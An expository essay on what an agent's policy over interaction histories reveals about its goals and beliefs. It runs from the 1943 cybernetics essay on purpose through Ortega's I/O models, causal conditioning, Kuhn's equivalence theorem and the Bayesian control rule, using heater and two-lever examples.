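# Describing agents by their inputs and outputs: what a policy over interaction histories shows about goals and beliefs

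## What it means to describe an agent by its inputs and outputs

An input-output description of an agent specifies how the agent responds to its inputs, but not the mechanism that produces those responses. An agent in this broad sense need not be intelligent or alive. In *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments*, Ortega (2010) uses the term "autonomous system" for anything with an observable stream of inputs and outputs, such as a calculator, a human cell, an animal, a computer program or a robot. Such a system needs a boundary between inside and outside, with symbols passing across it in both directions.

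People usually explain what an agent does by what it wants and believes, but a list of its inputs and outputs includes neither. The problem of how much an observer can infer about them from such a list goes back at least to the beginnings of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which took shape in the 1940s.

### Behaviour and purpose in 1943

The founding text of this approach is *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), an essay by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, a physiologist, a mathematician and an engineer. It set out to define the study of things by their behaviour and to rescue the concept of purpose. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would use tracking data to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell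 reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the difference between the current state of affairs and an intended one. Engineers already knew this principle from steam-engine governors and thermostats, but applying it to animals and people was new.

The definitions are very broad. An object's output is any change that the object produces in its surroundings. Its input is any event outside the object that modifies it in any manner. An investigator who follows what Rosenblueth and colleagues call the behaviouristic method examines the output and its relation to the input, and ignores how the object is put together. They contrast this with the functional method, whose main concern is the object's internal organisation and for which its dealings with the surroundings are incidental. (Readers used to hearing "functional" for what a thing does should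 note that here the word refers to how the thing works inside.)

Whether two things count as alike can depend on how an investigator studies them. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) argued that machines and organisms fall into the same broad classes when studied by their behaviour, but differ deeply in how they work. For example, a television receiver of the time scanned a picture point by point, at about 20 million points per second, whereas the human eye has some 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods operating side by side.

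Wiener later gave engineers a vocabulary for the same contrast in the preface to the second edition of *Cybernetics* (1961). A black box performs a definite operation on its present and past inputs, but the investigator need not know the structure that performs it. A white box is one whose structure the engineer has chosen to secure a given relation between input and output. Wiener described how to copy a black box with a set of white boxes. The engineer feeds the same random noise into all of them, multiplies each white box's output by the black box's output, and averages the product. That average determines the white box's weight in the combined copy. The finished copy can match the black box in operation while differing vastly from it inside, so an investigator who has only the inputs and outputs cannot tell the two apart.

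Rosenblueth and colleagues define behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. This definition is too broad to be useful, so they narrow it through a series of divisions, each of which splits only the class named first in the row above.

| Division | What decides it | Example of the first | Example of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active or passive | Whether the object itself supplies the energy of its output | A self-propelled torpedo | A thrown object; a soaring bird |
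| Purposeful or random | Whether one may interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal | A torpedo that seeks its target | A roulette wheel |
| With or without feedback | Whether signals from the goal modify the action while it is under way | A machine that steers by the light of a moving target | A snake's strike at a frog |
| Predictive or non-predictive | Whether the behaviour extrapolates the goal's path | A cat running to where the mouse will be | An amoeba following a source |

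The word "purposeful" causes most of the philosophical trouble. It describes behaviour that "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where a goal is a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism behaves purposefully in this sense. A clock does not, because its movement does not tend toward a final condition, even though it is orderly and someone designed the clock for a purpose. A roulette wheel is built specifically to lack purpose. A person can fire a gun to achieve a goal but can also fire it at random, so reaching a goal is not part of the gun's own performance. These cases distinguish the purposes of designers and users from any purpose in the machine's own behaviour.

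"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" does not specify who is to interpret an act as purposeful, or on what evidence. It concedes that its definition is "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but keeps the concept of purpose because it is useful. It defends the concept by pointing to voluntary action. A person who decides to drink from a glass selects a purpose, not a sequence of muscle contractions. An experimenter who stimulates the motor cortex causes a movement without causing a purpose. The paper therefore considers the purpose of a voluntary act "a physiological fact" rather than a matter of arbitrary interpretation.

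This defence is hard to reconcile with the method it is meant to support. If the willed movement and the stimulated one look the same from outside, the difference between them lies in the nervous system, which the behaviouristic method excludes by definition. Even the torpedo example includes a remark about its mechanism. The 1943 essay therefore contains two ideas of purpose, one that an observer reads into behaviour and one that is a fact about the internal workings of the thing observed, and it does not show that the two coincide. The philosopher Richard Taylor soon objected to the criteria and, according to Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply, to almost everything else in the essay.

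"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" reserves the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which signals from the goal hold back outputs that would otherwise overshoot it. The error, meaning the difference between the object's present state and the final state, controls what the object does next. Teleology in this sense does not require a cause that comes later than its effect, as the traditional idea did, because the error exists before the behaviour it controls.

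"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" describes how feedback can fail in a machine that chases a moving light. If the machine overshoots badly, the light delivers a stronger signal from the other side, the machine swings back too far, and the swings grow until it misses altogether. The paper notes the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. It suggests from this likeness that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement. That may be a good conjecture about internal organisation, but a likeness between two outputs could not confirm it alone.

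"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" presents its classification of behaviour as one of many possible. It says that each division arbitrarily picks out one feature and lumps together everything that lacks it, and that behaviour could just as well be sorted by whether output is proportional to input.

### The basic terms

Later work replaces "any change" and "any event" with symbols from fixed lists. An action is a symbol the agent sends, and an observation is a symbol it receives. In Ortega's set-up, the agent acts and then receives an observation, and this repeats for a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. He kept the lists of symbols finite because he thought the core problems of agent design arguably arise even in this simple case.

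The history is the sequence of actions and observations exchanged so far. The environment is whatever produces the observations. Ortega's definition is symmetrical, so the environment of an autonomous system is another autonomous system, and which one we call the "agent" is only a convention.

A policy is the rule that gives the agent's action after every possible history or, if the agent acts partly at random, the probability of each action. Russell and Norvig, in the chapter *Intelligent Agents* of their textbook on artificial intelligence, present this rule as a table in which each row pairs a sequence of percepts (their word for observations) with an action. Their example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It perceives which square it is in and whether that square is dirty, then sucks up the dirt if there is any and otherwise moves to the other square. Changing the actions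 in the table gives a different agent. An experimenter could in principle build the table by trying every sequence and recording the response, repeating each sequence many times if the agent randomises. Russell and Norvig distinguish this table from the program that runs inside the agent and produces the responses.

They also treat "agent" as a tool for analysing systems and deny that it divides the world into agents and non-agents. One can describe a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display 4 after receiving "2 + 2 =", but the description hardly helps anyone to understand calculators. This continues the 1943 idea that behaviour "may be interpreted" as directed at a goal, with usefulness as the test of the interpretation.

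Utility is a number that measures how desirable a complete history is. Russell and Norvig's "performance measure" is nearly the same, but it scores the successive states of the environment. Their examples show that the best behavior depends on the measure chosen. If the score is the amount of dirt collected, the best cleaner may suck up the dirt, dump it on the floor and suck it up again. If the score is one point for each clean square at each step, the simple cleaner described above does as well as any agent could, under certain assumptions about its environment. If there is also a penalty for each movement, the same cleaner does poorly because it keeps moving back and forth between two clean squares. Its table of responses is identical with and without the penalty, so the table can't be used to determine which scoring is right.

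An agent's beliefs here are what it expects to observe, given what has happened so far and what it does next. A policy does not include these expectations. Ortega calls the policy the minimal statistical description of a system's behaviour and adds that it does not explain what the system is trying to accomplish. To formalise purpose, he introduces a second set of probabilities, the system's predictions of its own inputs, which represent its assumptions about its environment.

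Behaviour sometimes seems to reveal such an assumption. A dung beetle fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance to its nest, and if somebody removes the ball on the way, the beetle carries on and makes the same plugging movements without it. Russell and Norvig take this to show that evolution has built an assumption into the beetle's behaviour. One might equally say that the beetle believes it still has the ball, or that it has no beliefs about the ball and follows a fixed routine, since the observed movements fit all three descriptions.

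### A heater controller

The difficulty is easier to handle in a much smaller case. A controller has two actions, heat and off, and two possible observations, cold and warm. The interaction lasts two steps. In each step the controller acts and then receives an observation, which gives the sequence a1 o1 a2 o2. The controller starts with off, then heats if o1 is cold and stays off if o1 is warm.

| History so far | Next action |
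|---|---|
| Nothing yet | off |
| off, cold | heat |
| off, warm | off |
| heat, cold | heat |
| heat, warm | off |

The last two rows cover histories that this controller never produces, because its first action is always off. A complete table must still include them, and here they are filled in using the same rule. The second reading has no row because no action follows it, but it still matters for judging the outcome.

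An observer following the 1943 account would probably call this behaviour purposeful and name a warm room as the goal, because the second action depends on the first reading, much as the torpedo's course depends on its target. Yet the table does not show that the controller corrects an error. It does so only if heating makes a warm reading more likely, which depends on the room and the wiring. If someone mistakenly connected the "heat" signal to a cooling unit, every entry in the table would stay the same, but the controller would make a cold room colder.

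The opening action can also be explained in more than one way. Perhaps the controller wants warmth at both steps, dislikes spending fuel, and expects the room to be warm already. Perhaps it cares only about the final reading and believes early heat is wasted because it won't last. Or perhaps it is a simple switch, and describing it as wanting and expecting things adds nothing. Each account fits every response the controller gives. What can an observer learn from a complete table of these responses about what the controller wants and believes?

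## The policy: a probability for every action after every history

Each row of the heater controller's table had a single action, but for a random policy each row must give a probability for every action. After "off, cold", for instance, a controller might heat with probability 0.8 and stay off with probability 0.2. Ortega calls this description the output model and defines it with a finite alphabet of actions, a finite alphabet of observations and a horizon T. For each step t from 1 to T, and each history of t − 1 completed exchanges, the policy P assigns a probability to every action, and these probabilities add up to 1. P(a | h) is the probability of action a after history h.

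The policy may depend on any part of the history, however old. Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) instead call such a function an "agent" in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, and keep "policy" for a rule that uses only the latest observation.

Ortega draws a policy as a tree. The root is a square, where the agent acts. Each action leads to a circle, where an observation arrives, and each observation leads to the next square. The leaves are complete histories. The policy assigns a probability to every branch that leaves a square, but none to the branches that leave circles. An environment Q provides those probabilities as Q(o | h a), the probability of observation o after history h and the latest action a.

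### Coupling the policy to an environment

Once every branch has a number, the tree fixes the probability of every leaf. Ortega calls the result the generative distribution, G. It takes its action probabilities from P and its observation probabilities from Q, so a two-step history has the probability

G(a1 o1 a2 o2) = P(a1) × Q(o1 | a1) × P(a2 | a1 o1) × Q(o2 | a1 o1 a2).

Suppose the controller starts with off with probability 0.9 and, after off and cold, heats with probability 0.8. Suppose also that the room gives a cold reading after off with probability 0.6, and a warm reading after off, cold, heat with probability 0.7. The history "off, cold, heat, warm" then has probability 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.3024. Since the order of multiplication does not matter, the factors can be sorted by owner:

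G(a1 o1 a2 o2) = [P(a1) × P(a2 | a1 o1)] × [Q(o1 | a1) × Q(o2 | a1 o1 a2)].

The controller contributes 0.72 and the room 0.42. With T steps, each bracket has T factors. Alexander and colleagues state the same factorisation as a lemma.

Moving the controller to another room changes only the second bracket, so the first bracket contains everything we could learn about the controller from an outside experiment. If two policies give different products for some history, we can distinguish them with an environment that returns the observations in that history whatever the agent does. The history will occur at different rates under the two policies. If their products agree for every history, the policies are indistinguishable in every environment.

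Ortega and Braun (2010), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, point out that a set of such probabilities has a full meaning only once the system is coupled to another. The probability of "cold" in Q is the rate at which the room produces cold readings, while the agent's own probability of "cold" is only a prediction, which the coupling does not use.

### Why the product is not an ordinary conditional probability

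For any fixed sequence of observations, the products of the policy's action probabilities add up to 1 over all sequences of actions. These products usually differ from the conditional probability of the actions given the observations, as computed from records of the coupled system, although they look like it and Ortega writes them with the usual vertical bar.

Suppose a controller tosses a fair coin to choose between heat and off as its first action. The room then gives a warm first reading with probability 0.9 after heat and 0.1 after off. The controller heated in 90 per cent of the runs with a warm first reading, so G(heat | warm) is 0.9. The policy's own factor, P(heat), is 0.5 whatever the reading, because the controller acted before any reading arrived. The 0.9 depends on the room as well as the controller, so it would change if the room responded differently to heat and off.

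Information theorists have a separate notation for the policy's kind of product. *On Directed Information and Gambling* (2008) uses a double bar, which it credits to Kramer, and calls the operation causal conditioning. In the present setting,

P(a1 a2 || o1) = P(a1) × P(a2 | a1 o1).

Each factor depends only on what came before it. The last observation, o2, does not appear. The chain rule splits any joint distribution of two sequences into two products of this kind. Coupling uses the same identity in reverse, building the joint distribution from two products that come from separate systems.

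The two kinds of conditioning differ because of feedback. If the controller's actions did not affect the room's readings, a reading would give no information about an earlier action, and the double bar and the single bar would give the same probabilities. Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, trace the study of such two-way influence to Hans Marko's work in the 1960s. Marko modelled two parties in dialogue, each with its own random process, and applied the model to the social behaviour of two monkeys.

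Summing over the last action tests whether a table of probabilities for whole action sequences could have come from a policy. The sum must equal the probability of the shorter action sequence and must not change with the latest observation. In the coin-toss example, the policy's products give 0.5 for heat at step 1 for either reading. The ordinary conditional probabilities fail the test because they give 0.9 if the reading is warm and 0.1 if it is cold. This requirement, called the causality condition, allows actions to depend on past observations but not on future ones.

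Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, places the mirror image of this condition on environments. He calls a distribution over observations "chronological" if summing over the latest observation gives a result that does not depend on the latest action. For the deterministic case, he describes two Turing machines (idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes) joined by a pair of tapes. The agent writes an action on one tape, the environment reads it and writes an observation on the other, and the agent reads that before writing again. Neither machine can read a symbol that the other has not yet written. Each also has a work tape that the other cannot access, and the distribution omits these work tapes.

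### Transducers and the order of moves

One can also describe how an agent's behaviour changes from one step to the next, instead of listing a response for every history in advance. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) do this with what they call a transducer, which consists of a probability distribution over outputs and a rule. The rule takes the output just emitted and the input that follows, and returns another transducer. This new transducer describes all of the system's remaining behaviour, given what has just happened. McGregor and colleagues call the change from one transducer to the next "evolution".

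The heater controller is a small example if it runs forever, always heating after a cold reading and staying off after a warm one. It starts as a transducer that emits off. After a warm reading it becomes the same transducer again, since it will again emit off and then follow the readings. After a cold reading it becomes a second transducer, which emits heat. The second transducer stays the same after a cold reading and becomes the first again after a warm one. The full table therefore has infinitely many rows but only two distinct patterns of future behaviour. Both patterns can be identified from the outputs alone, without looking for two matching states inside the controller.

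McGregor and colleagues prove that transducers carry the same information as families of probabilities that satisfy the causality condition. Multiplying the output probabilities along each path turns a transducer into such a family. Dividing the probability of the longer sequence by the probability of the output that has just occurred recovers the transducer. This division is ordinary Bayesian conditioning on an input and an output. They do not claim the idea is new, and they cite Hutter's chronological distributions as an equivalent object. They are interested in how the behaviour evolves.

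The order of moves differs slightly between these works. Ortega and Hutter let the agent act first and the environment respond within the same step. A transducer also emits its first output before it receives anything. But if the environment is a transducer too, both emit at once, so an action can affect only the next observation. Ortega's scheme includes this as the special case in which Q ignores the latest action. Alexander and colleagues have the environment move first, with a "percept" that contains an observation and a reward. Their agent always receives a percept before it acts, so its table has no row for the empty history.

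### How many numbers a policy needs

With two actions and two observations, there is one history before step 1, four before step 2, and four times as many at each further step. Each history needs only one number, the probability of heat, because the probability of off is the remainder. Two steps need 1 + 4 = 5 numbers, and ten steps need 1 + 4 + 16 + ... + 4^9 = 349,525. In general, there are (actions × observations)^(t−1) histories before step t, and each needs one fewer number than there are actions.

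Describing the room over two steps takes 10 numbers, 2 for the first reading and 8 for the second. With the controller's 5, that makes 15, the number needed to specify an arbitrary distribution over the 16 complete histories.

Most systems have alphabets so large that nobody could write down the table. Hutter considered an agent that takes input from a digital camera and outputs images on a monitor. For scale, he suggested a lifetime of 2^32 cycles and 2^65536 possible combinations of action and input. Such an agent would not live long enough to receive every possible input even once, and an experimenter could not fill in its table by trial. The policy is still well defined, so we can reason about it without the full table.

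If every probability is 0 or 1, the policy is deterministic. Five rows with two choices each give 2^5 = 32 deterministic two-step policies, but many of these differ only in rows they never use. A controller that always starts with off will never face a history that begins with heat, so its choices in those two rows make no difference in any room. Only its first action, its response to cold and its response to warm matter, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 distinct behaviors, each corresponding to four complete tables. Over ten steps, a deterministic policy can reach only 1,023 of its 349,525 rows, because the readings determine its actions.

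Hutter's deterministic policies are functions of the observations alone, so his count is the smaller one. An agent that follows a deterministic rule can work out its past actions from its observations. The rule fixes the first action, the first observation then determines the second action, and so on, so the rule doesn't need past actions as an input. This does not work for a random policy, because the observations do not determine which actions were chosen at random.

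### Responses to histories that never occur

The environment can make some histories off-path, meaning that they never occur. For example, if a room always becomes warm after heating, the history "heat, cold" never occurs there. The policy still needs an entry for that history because it describes the controller independently of any particular room, and the same controller might be used in a draughtier room that stays cold after heating.

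The case for keeping a history that the policy itself rules out is weaker, since no environment could produce it. Alexander and colleagues still require a response there, following a convention of Legg and Hutter, and say that this simplifies many definitions. Without these entries, every formula that multiplies or compares policies would need an exception. McGregor and colleagues exclude such histories. Their rule for evolving a transducer accepts only outputs with positive probability, since conditioning on an impossible output would mean dividing by zero. If transducers are cut off after two outputs, their definition gives 8 deterministic ones, while Ortega's gives 32.

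The idle entries matter if something other than the policy can set an action. If a technician forces the heater on at step 1, the rows for "heat, cold" and "heat, warm" specify what the controller does next. Someone who only feeds readings to the controller can never discover those entries, so any claim about them must rest on knowledge of the mechanism or on an assumption. The two definitions agree for a policy that gives every action a nonzero probability in every row.

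### One draw at the start or a draw at every step

An agent that acts at random might toss a fresh coin, perhaps a biased one, each time it has to act, or it might draw one complete deterministic table at the start and follow it to the end. Game theorists call the first method a behaviour strategy and the second a mixed strategy. Kuhn proved in 1953 that the two are equivalent for a player with perfect recall. In the precise version given in the open-access textbook *Game Theory* (2015), for every mixed strategy there is a behaviour strategy that gives the same distribution over final outcomes, whatever strategies the other players use. Here the environment takes the place of the other players, and the final outcomes are complete histories.

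*Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Intrinsic Form* (2020) defines perfect recall as a player knowing, at each move, at least what they did and knew at their earlier moves. A policy in Ortega's sense always meets this requirement because each row corresponds to a full history.

To turn a policy into a single draw, give each deterministic table d a weight equal to the product of the policy's probabilities for d's entries:

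w(d) = the product, over all histories h, of P(d(h) | h).

For the two-step controller this is a product of five numbers. If we add up the weights of all tables that take action a1 first and action a2 after a1 o1, the factors for the other three rows sum to 1, because the entries in those rows run through all their possibilities. The total is P(a1) × P(a2 | a1 o1), which is the policy's product for that history.

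The reverse direction starts from any set of weights on deterministic tables. Let W(h) be the total weight of the tables that would have taken every action in history h, given its observations, and let W(h, a) be the weight of those that would also take action a next. Then

P(a | h) = W(h, a) / W(h).

Alexander and colleagues use a more general form of this formula, in which the agents drawn may themselves act randomly. They interpret it as the reasoning of someone who knows that one of several agents is acting, but not which one, and who updates the odds by Bayes' rule after each action. If W(h) is zero, no table in the draw could have produced the history and the formula is undefined, so they assign equal probability to every action there. The mixture's probability of each history is the weighted average of the separate agents' probabilities. Its expected total reward is therefore the weighted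 average of theirs, so mixing agents this way cannot create a joint weakness worse than the average of their separate ones.

The equivalence does not imply that one coin toss can replace two. The next table compares a controller that tosses a fair coin once and uses the result for both steps with one that tosses at each step.

| Actions at steps 1 and 2 | One toss for both steps | A toss at each step |
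|---|---|---|
| heat, heat | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| heat, off | 0 | 1/4 |
| off, heat | 0 | 1/4 |
| off, off | 1/2 | 1/4 |

These are different policies, and anyone who watched a few dozen runs could tell them apart. Kuhn's theorem implies that each has both a one-draw form and a step-by-step form. The one-draw form of the single-toss controller puts weight 1/2 on each of "always heat" and "always off". Once the controller has heated, only "always heat" is consistent with its history, so the formula gives a probability of 1 for heating again. In step-by-step form, this controller tosses a coin at step 1 and repeats the same action at step 2. The one-draw form of the controller that tosses every time gives each of the 32 tables weight 1/32.

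A controller that tosses afresh at each step may be unable to imitate the single toss if it forgets its first action. Suppose it does forget, and the readings give it no information. It heats with probability p at step 1 and, independently, with probability q at step 2. To avoid "heat, off" it needs p = 0 or q = 1. If p = 0 it never produces "heat, heat", and if q = 1 it never produces "off, off", so it cannot imitate the single toss. *Game Theory* uses the same argument on a one-player game to show that the theorem fails without perfect recall. Fresh tosses can also produce behaviour that a single draw between deterministic rules cannot. A controller that cannot tell step 1 from step 2 has only two deterministic rules, always heat and always off. No draw between them yields "heat, off", which fresh tosses yield a quarter of the time. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form*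 (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2021) proves that perfect recall is both necessary and sufficient for the equivalence, in a setting that also allows a continuous range of actions.

A policy has only one step-by-step form, apart from off-path entries, but it can have many one-draw forms. For example, a controller that starts with off and then heats with probability 1/2 after either reading might have drawn, with equal odds, between a table that always heats at step 2 and a table that never does. It might instead have drawn, with the same odds, between a thermostat, which heats after cold and not after warm, and a table that does the opposite. Only in the second draw do the tables' actions depend on the reading. No experiment on the inputs and outputs can distinguish the two draws, because each run contains just one first reading, and the controller heats half the time after either reading.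 Saying that the controller "is a thermostat half the time" therefore describes one way to build it, and the policy gives no reason to prefer that way.

The same reasoning applies to environments. Hutter builds a random environment from a probability distribution over deterministic ones. The probability of a sequence of observations, given the agent's actions, is the total probability of the deterministic environments that would produce those observations in response to those actions. He says the distribution can describe either an environment that really behaves at random or our uncertainty about which deterministic environment is the real one.

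The random draw of an action must not depend on anything outside the history that could also affect the environment. Alexander and colleagues give the example of a program that checks the computer's clock and plays as one agent in the morning and another in the afternoon. Such a program is easy to write, but it has no counterpart in a framework without a clock.

### What finite alphabets and a fixed horizon make possible

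With finite alphabets and a fixed horizon, every object so far is a finite list, and every probability comes from adding and multiplying. The table can be filled with any non-negative numbers that add up to 1 in each row, and the result is a valid policy. With continuous alphabets, the theory has to exclude some decision rules from the start. In an example from Heymann and colleagues, one party in a bargaining game offers a share between 0 and 1, and the other accepts if the offer falls in a chosen set. If that set is so irregular that standard probability theory cannot assign it a probability, the chance of acceptance is undefined.

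Hutter explains what each assumption contributes. A finite set of inputs, or a bound on the rewards, ensures that expected rewards exist. A finite set of actions ensures that some action is best. (If an agent could name any number below 1 and receive it as its reward, it would have no best choice.) A finite horizon rules out total rewards that never converge. Alexander and colleagues let interactions run forever, so they consider only environments where the total reward converges. This excludes, for example, an environment that gives rewards of −1 and +1 in alternation, where the total is not well defined for any agent because it keeps alternating between −1 and 0.

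A policy can be defined without a fixed horizon. McGregor and colleagues drop the horizon and still avoid most of the technical difficulty by handling one symbol at a time, so each distribution they use is over a finite set. This relies on Kolmogorov's theorem that consistent probabilities for finite sequences of every length determine the probabilities for infinite sequences. Ortega and Braun also work with endless interactions and specify them by the same one-step probabilities that fill the rows of a finite table.

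## Predictions about observations, and why an agent's own actions are not evidence

Ortega calls the agent's own predictions its input model. It consists of the probabilities P(o | h a) that the agent assigns to each observation o after history h and action a. An input model has the same form as an environment, but it describes what the agent expects. It plays no part in coupling a policy to an environment.

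The policy and the input model together form what Ortega calls the I/O model, or joint model. Multiplying along a path gives a probability for each complete history:

P(a1 o1 a2 o2) = P(a1) × P(o1 | a1) × P(a2 | a1 o1) × P(o2 | a1 o1 a2).

The controller in the earlier example starts with "off" with probability 0.9 and heats after "off, cold" with probability 0.8. If it expects a cold first reading with probability 0.3 and then a warm one with probability 0.9, its joint model gives "off, cold, heat, warm" a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.1944. In the example's room, this history occurs with probability 0.3024. Ortega calls the action probabilities in this product propensities, because the agent follows them when it acts, and the observation probabilities plausibilities, because they represent its assumptions.

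In Ortega's definition, an agent "knows" its environment if P(o | h a) = Q(o | h a) for every history, action and observation. If the room gives cold readings 60 per cent of the time, an agent that knows the room expects cold with probability 0.6, though it may be unable to tell whether the next reading will be cold. The definition also covers histories that the agent's own policy never produces. A controller that never heats at step 1 could assign the right probability to every reading it will ever receive and still not know the room, if it is wrong about what early heating would do. Ortega concedes that real agents rarely meet the condition, but considers it a useful approximation.

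### Same policy, different predictions

Two controllers can have the same policy but make different predictions. Suppose that after "off, cold, heat", one expects heating to work and gives a warm reading probability 0.9, while the other expects it to fail and gives 0.1. In the room from the earlier example, both produce "off, cold, heat, warm" with probability 0.3024. Their probabilities also match for every other history, in every room, because the coupling does not depend on an agent's predictions. No experiment on inputs and outputs can distinguish the two controllers.

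The difference in predictions might still be measurable inside a machine. Ortega and Braun describe an agent that stores its experience in binary, with shorter codewords for symbols that its joint model makes more likely. The first controller would need about 0.15 bits to store that warm reading, and the second about 3.3. In their example, a robot designed to explore nature might use less memory for natural images than for artificial ones. An engineer who measured memory use could learn something about the agent's predictions, but the interaction history doesn't include memory use.

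The input model therefore comes from whoever designs or interprets the agent. Ortega and Braun (2013), in *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*, call both the policy and the predictions subjective because the designer chooses both unilaterally. A designer who picks the policy with the highest expected utility computes that expectation from the joint model, so different predictions often lead to different policies. Recovering the predictions the designer used requires information beyond the finished policy, such as how the policy would change if the goal were different.

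### An agent that is unsure which joint model applies

A designer can often list the environments an agent might face without knowing which one it will meet. Ortega and Braun assume that the designer has an expert for each environment m, a joint model P_m that describes environment m accurately and includes a policy that works well there. Pr(m) is the prior probability of environment m. The task is to build one agent that behaves as much as possible like the expert for the environment it meets.

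They measure the gap between the agent and an expert by relative entropy, the average number of extra bits it takes to encode symbols with a code built for the wrong distribution. At history h, the designer must choose action probabilities q(a) that make the average gap as small as possible:

Σ_m W_m(h) Σ_a P_m(a | h) log [P_m(a | h) / q(a)].

W_m(h) is the weight of expert m at that history, and the weights add up to 1. The numerators inside the logarithm do not depend on q, so the designer only has to minimise −Σ_a p(a) log q(a). Here p(a) = Σ_m W_m(h) P_m(a | h) is the weighted average of the experts' probabilities. The expression is smallest when q equals p, so the best agent mixes its experts' policies. The same argument shows that it should mix their predictions.

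The remaining choice is the weights. The naive answer is to apply Bayes' rule to the whole history. Each expert then counts in proportion to its prior and to the rate at which it would have produced that history in its own environment:

w_m(h) ∝ Pr(m) × [product of P_m's action probabilities] × [product of P_m's observation probabilities].

Ortega and Braun reject this answer because the agent itself produced the actions in h. They compare the agent to a statistician who observes a number x1, updates her model, and then uses the model to simulate a second number, x2. She would not update on x2, since it adds nothing to what the model already contains. But if the source she is studying responds to x2 with a third number, x3, she must condition on x2 to interpret x3, even though x2 itself is not evidence.

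Statisticians call a variable set in this way an intervention. To compute its effect, they replace the variable's usual probability by 1 for the chosen value and 0 for all others, and leave the rest of the model alone. This makes every action factor equal to 1 under every expert, so the factors drop out:

v_m(h) ∝ Pr(m) × [product of P_m's observation probabilities].

With these weights, the mixture is the Bayesian control rule. At each step the agent draws an expert at random according to the weights and takes an action from that expert's policy. When the observation arrives, the agent multiplies each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave to the observation, then rescales the weights. The action itself does not change the weights. Ortega and Braun trace the idea of acting on a random draw of beliefs to a 1933 paper by Thompson on drug trials. Thompson suggested that if the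 current evidence gives one drug a probability P of being the better one, a fraction P of the next patients should receive it and the rest the other.

The replacement step requires knowing which variables causally depend on which, as well as their joint distribution. Ortega and Braun point out that two causal orders can fit the same joint distribution and give different results under intervention. In their set-up, the environment comes first in the causal order, followed by the symbols in the order they occur.

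### Two levers

A machine has two levers. The good lever pays out with probability 0.8 and the other with 0.2. The agent has two experts. The left expert assumes that left is the good lever and pulls it with probability 0.9, and the right expert does the same for the right lever. Both experts start with weight 1/2. The agent pulls left and gets no payout. Given that pull, the probability of no payout is 0.2 if left is good and 0.8 if it is not.

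The naive weights are proportional to

left: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.09,
right: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04,

so the agent is 0.09 / 0.13 = 69 per cent confident in the left lever just after it failed to pay. Without the factors 0.9 and 0.1, the weights are 0.10 and 0.40, and confidence in the left lever falls to 20 per cent.

| Confidence that left is the good lever | Counting its own actions | Counting observations only |
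|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% |
| After pulling left | 90% | 50% |
| After no payout | 69% | 20% |
| After five such pulls in a row | 98% | 0.1% |

Ordinary probability theory gives the same answer as the intervention if we correctly describe how the agent chose its action. The agent chose its first pull from an even mixture of its experts, so it would have pulled left with probability 0.5 whichever lever was good. Because this probability is the same under both hypotheses, it cancels. The naive calculation instead uses 0.9 and 0.1, the probabilities that someone who knew the good lever would have pulled left, but the agent didn't have that knowledge when it pulled.

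The error compounds because each left pull multiplies the naive odds on the left lever by 9, while a missing payout divides them by only 4. Every failed left pull therefore makes the naive agent more confident in the left lever. If the right lever is the good one, a naive agent that starts on the left may keep pulling left indefinitely, except for the one pull in ten that the left expert makes on the right. After the first failure, the probability of pulling left again is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 under the control rule and 0.65 for the naive agent.

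### What the same pull tells somebody else

For an outside observer, the agent's actions are evidence about its policy. Suppose a technician who knows nothing about the levers tosses a coin to choose which of the two experts to install, and an observer who knows this sees a left pull and no payout. The pull makes it 90 per cent likely that the technician installed the left expert, but it is not evidence about which lever is good. Only the missing payout is, and it makes left 20 per cent likely to be the good lever. In the mixture of agents that Alexander and colleagues describe, the odds on each agent likewise depend only on the actions.

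Suppose instead that the technician did know which lever was good and installed the matching expert. The two questions then become one, and a left pull is a sign that left is good. For someone watching this expert, the correct figure is 69 per cent. The naive mixture's calculation is therefore valid for an observer of an informed expert, and goes wrong only when the agent applies it to its own choices. The agent's pull and the expert's pull appear as the same symbol in the history, but only the expert's pull was chosen using information about the levers.

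The observer cannot see the control-rule agent's weights either. Mixing the experts produces an ordinary policy, which pulls left with probability 0.5 at first, then 0.26 after a failed left pull and 0.74 after a successful one. Somebody could build an agent that looks those numbers up in a table, with no experts and no updating. Ortega compares a description in terms of uncertain beliefs to a program in a high-level language, which a designer writes for convenience and then compiles into machine code.

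### When the control rule finds the right expert

Ortega and Braun prove that the agent's action probabilities converge, with probability 1, to those of the expert that fits the real environment. The proof assumes that the list of experts is finite and includes that expert. It also requires two conditions they call consistency and boundedness.

Consistency requires an expert's policy to converge to the right expert's policy if the two experts make the same predictions wherever the right expert's policy leads. Suppose two experts make the same predictions about the ground floor of a building but different ones about the upper floor, and their policies take different routes that both stay on the ground floor. No observation there can distinguish the experts, so without consistency the agent may switch between their routes forever.

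Boundedness limits how far luck can shift the evidence against a wrong expert. This evidence is a running total of log-probability ratios, and the proof requires the total to stay, with high probability, within a fixed distance of its average, whichever experts' policies the agent has been using.

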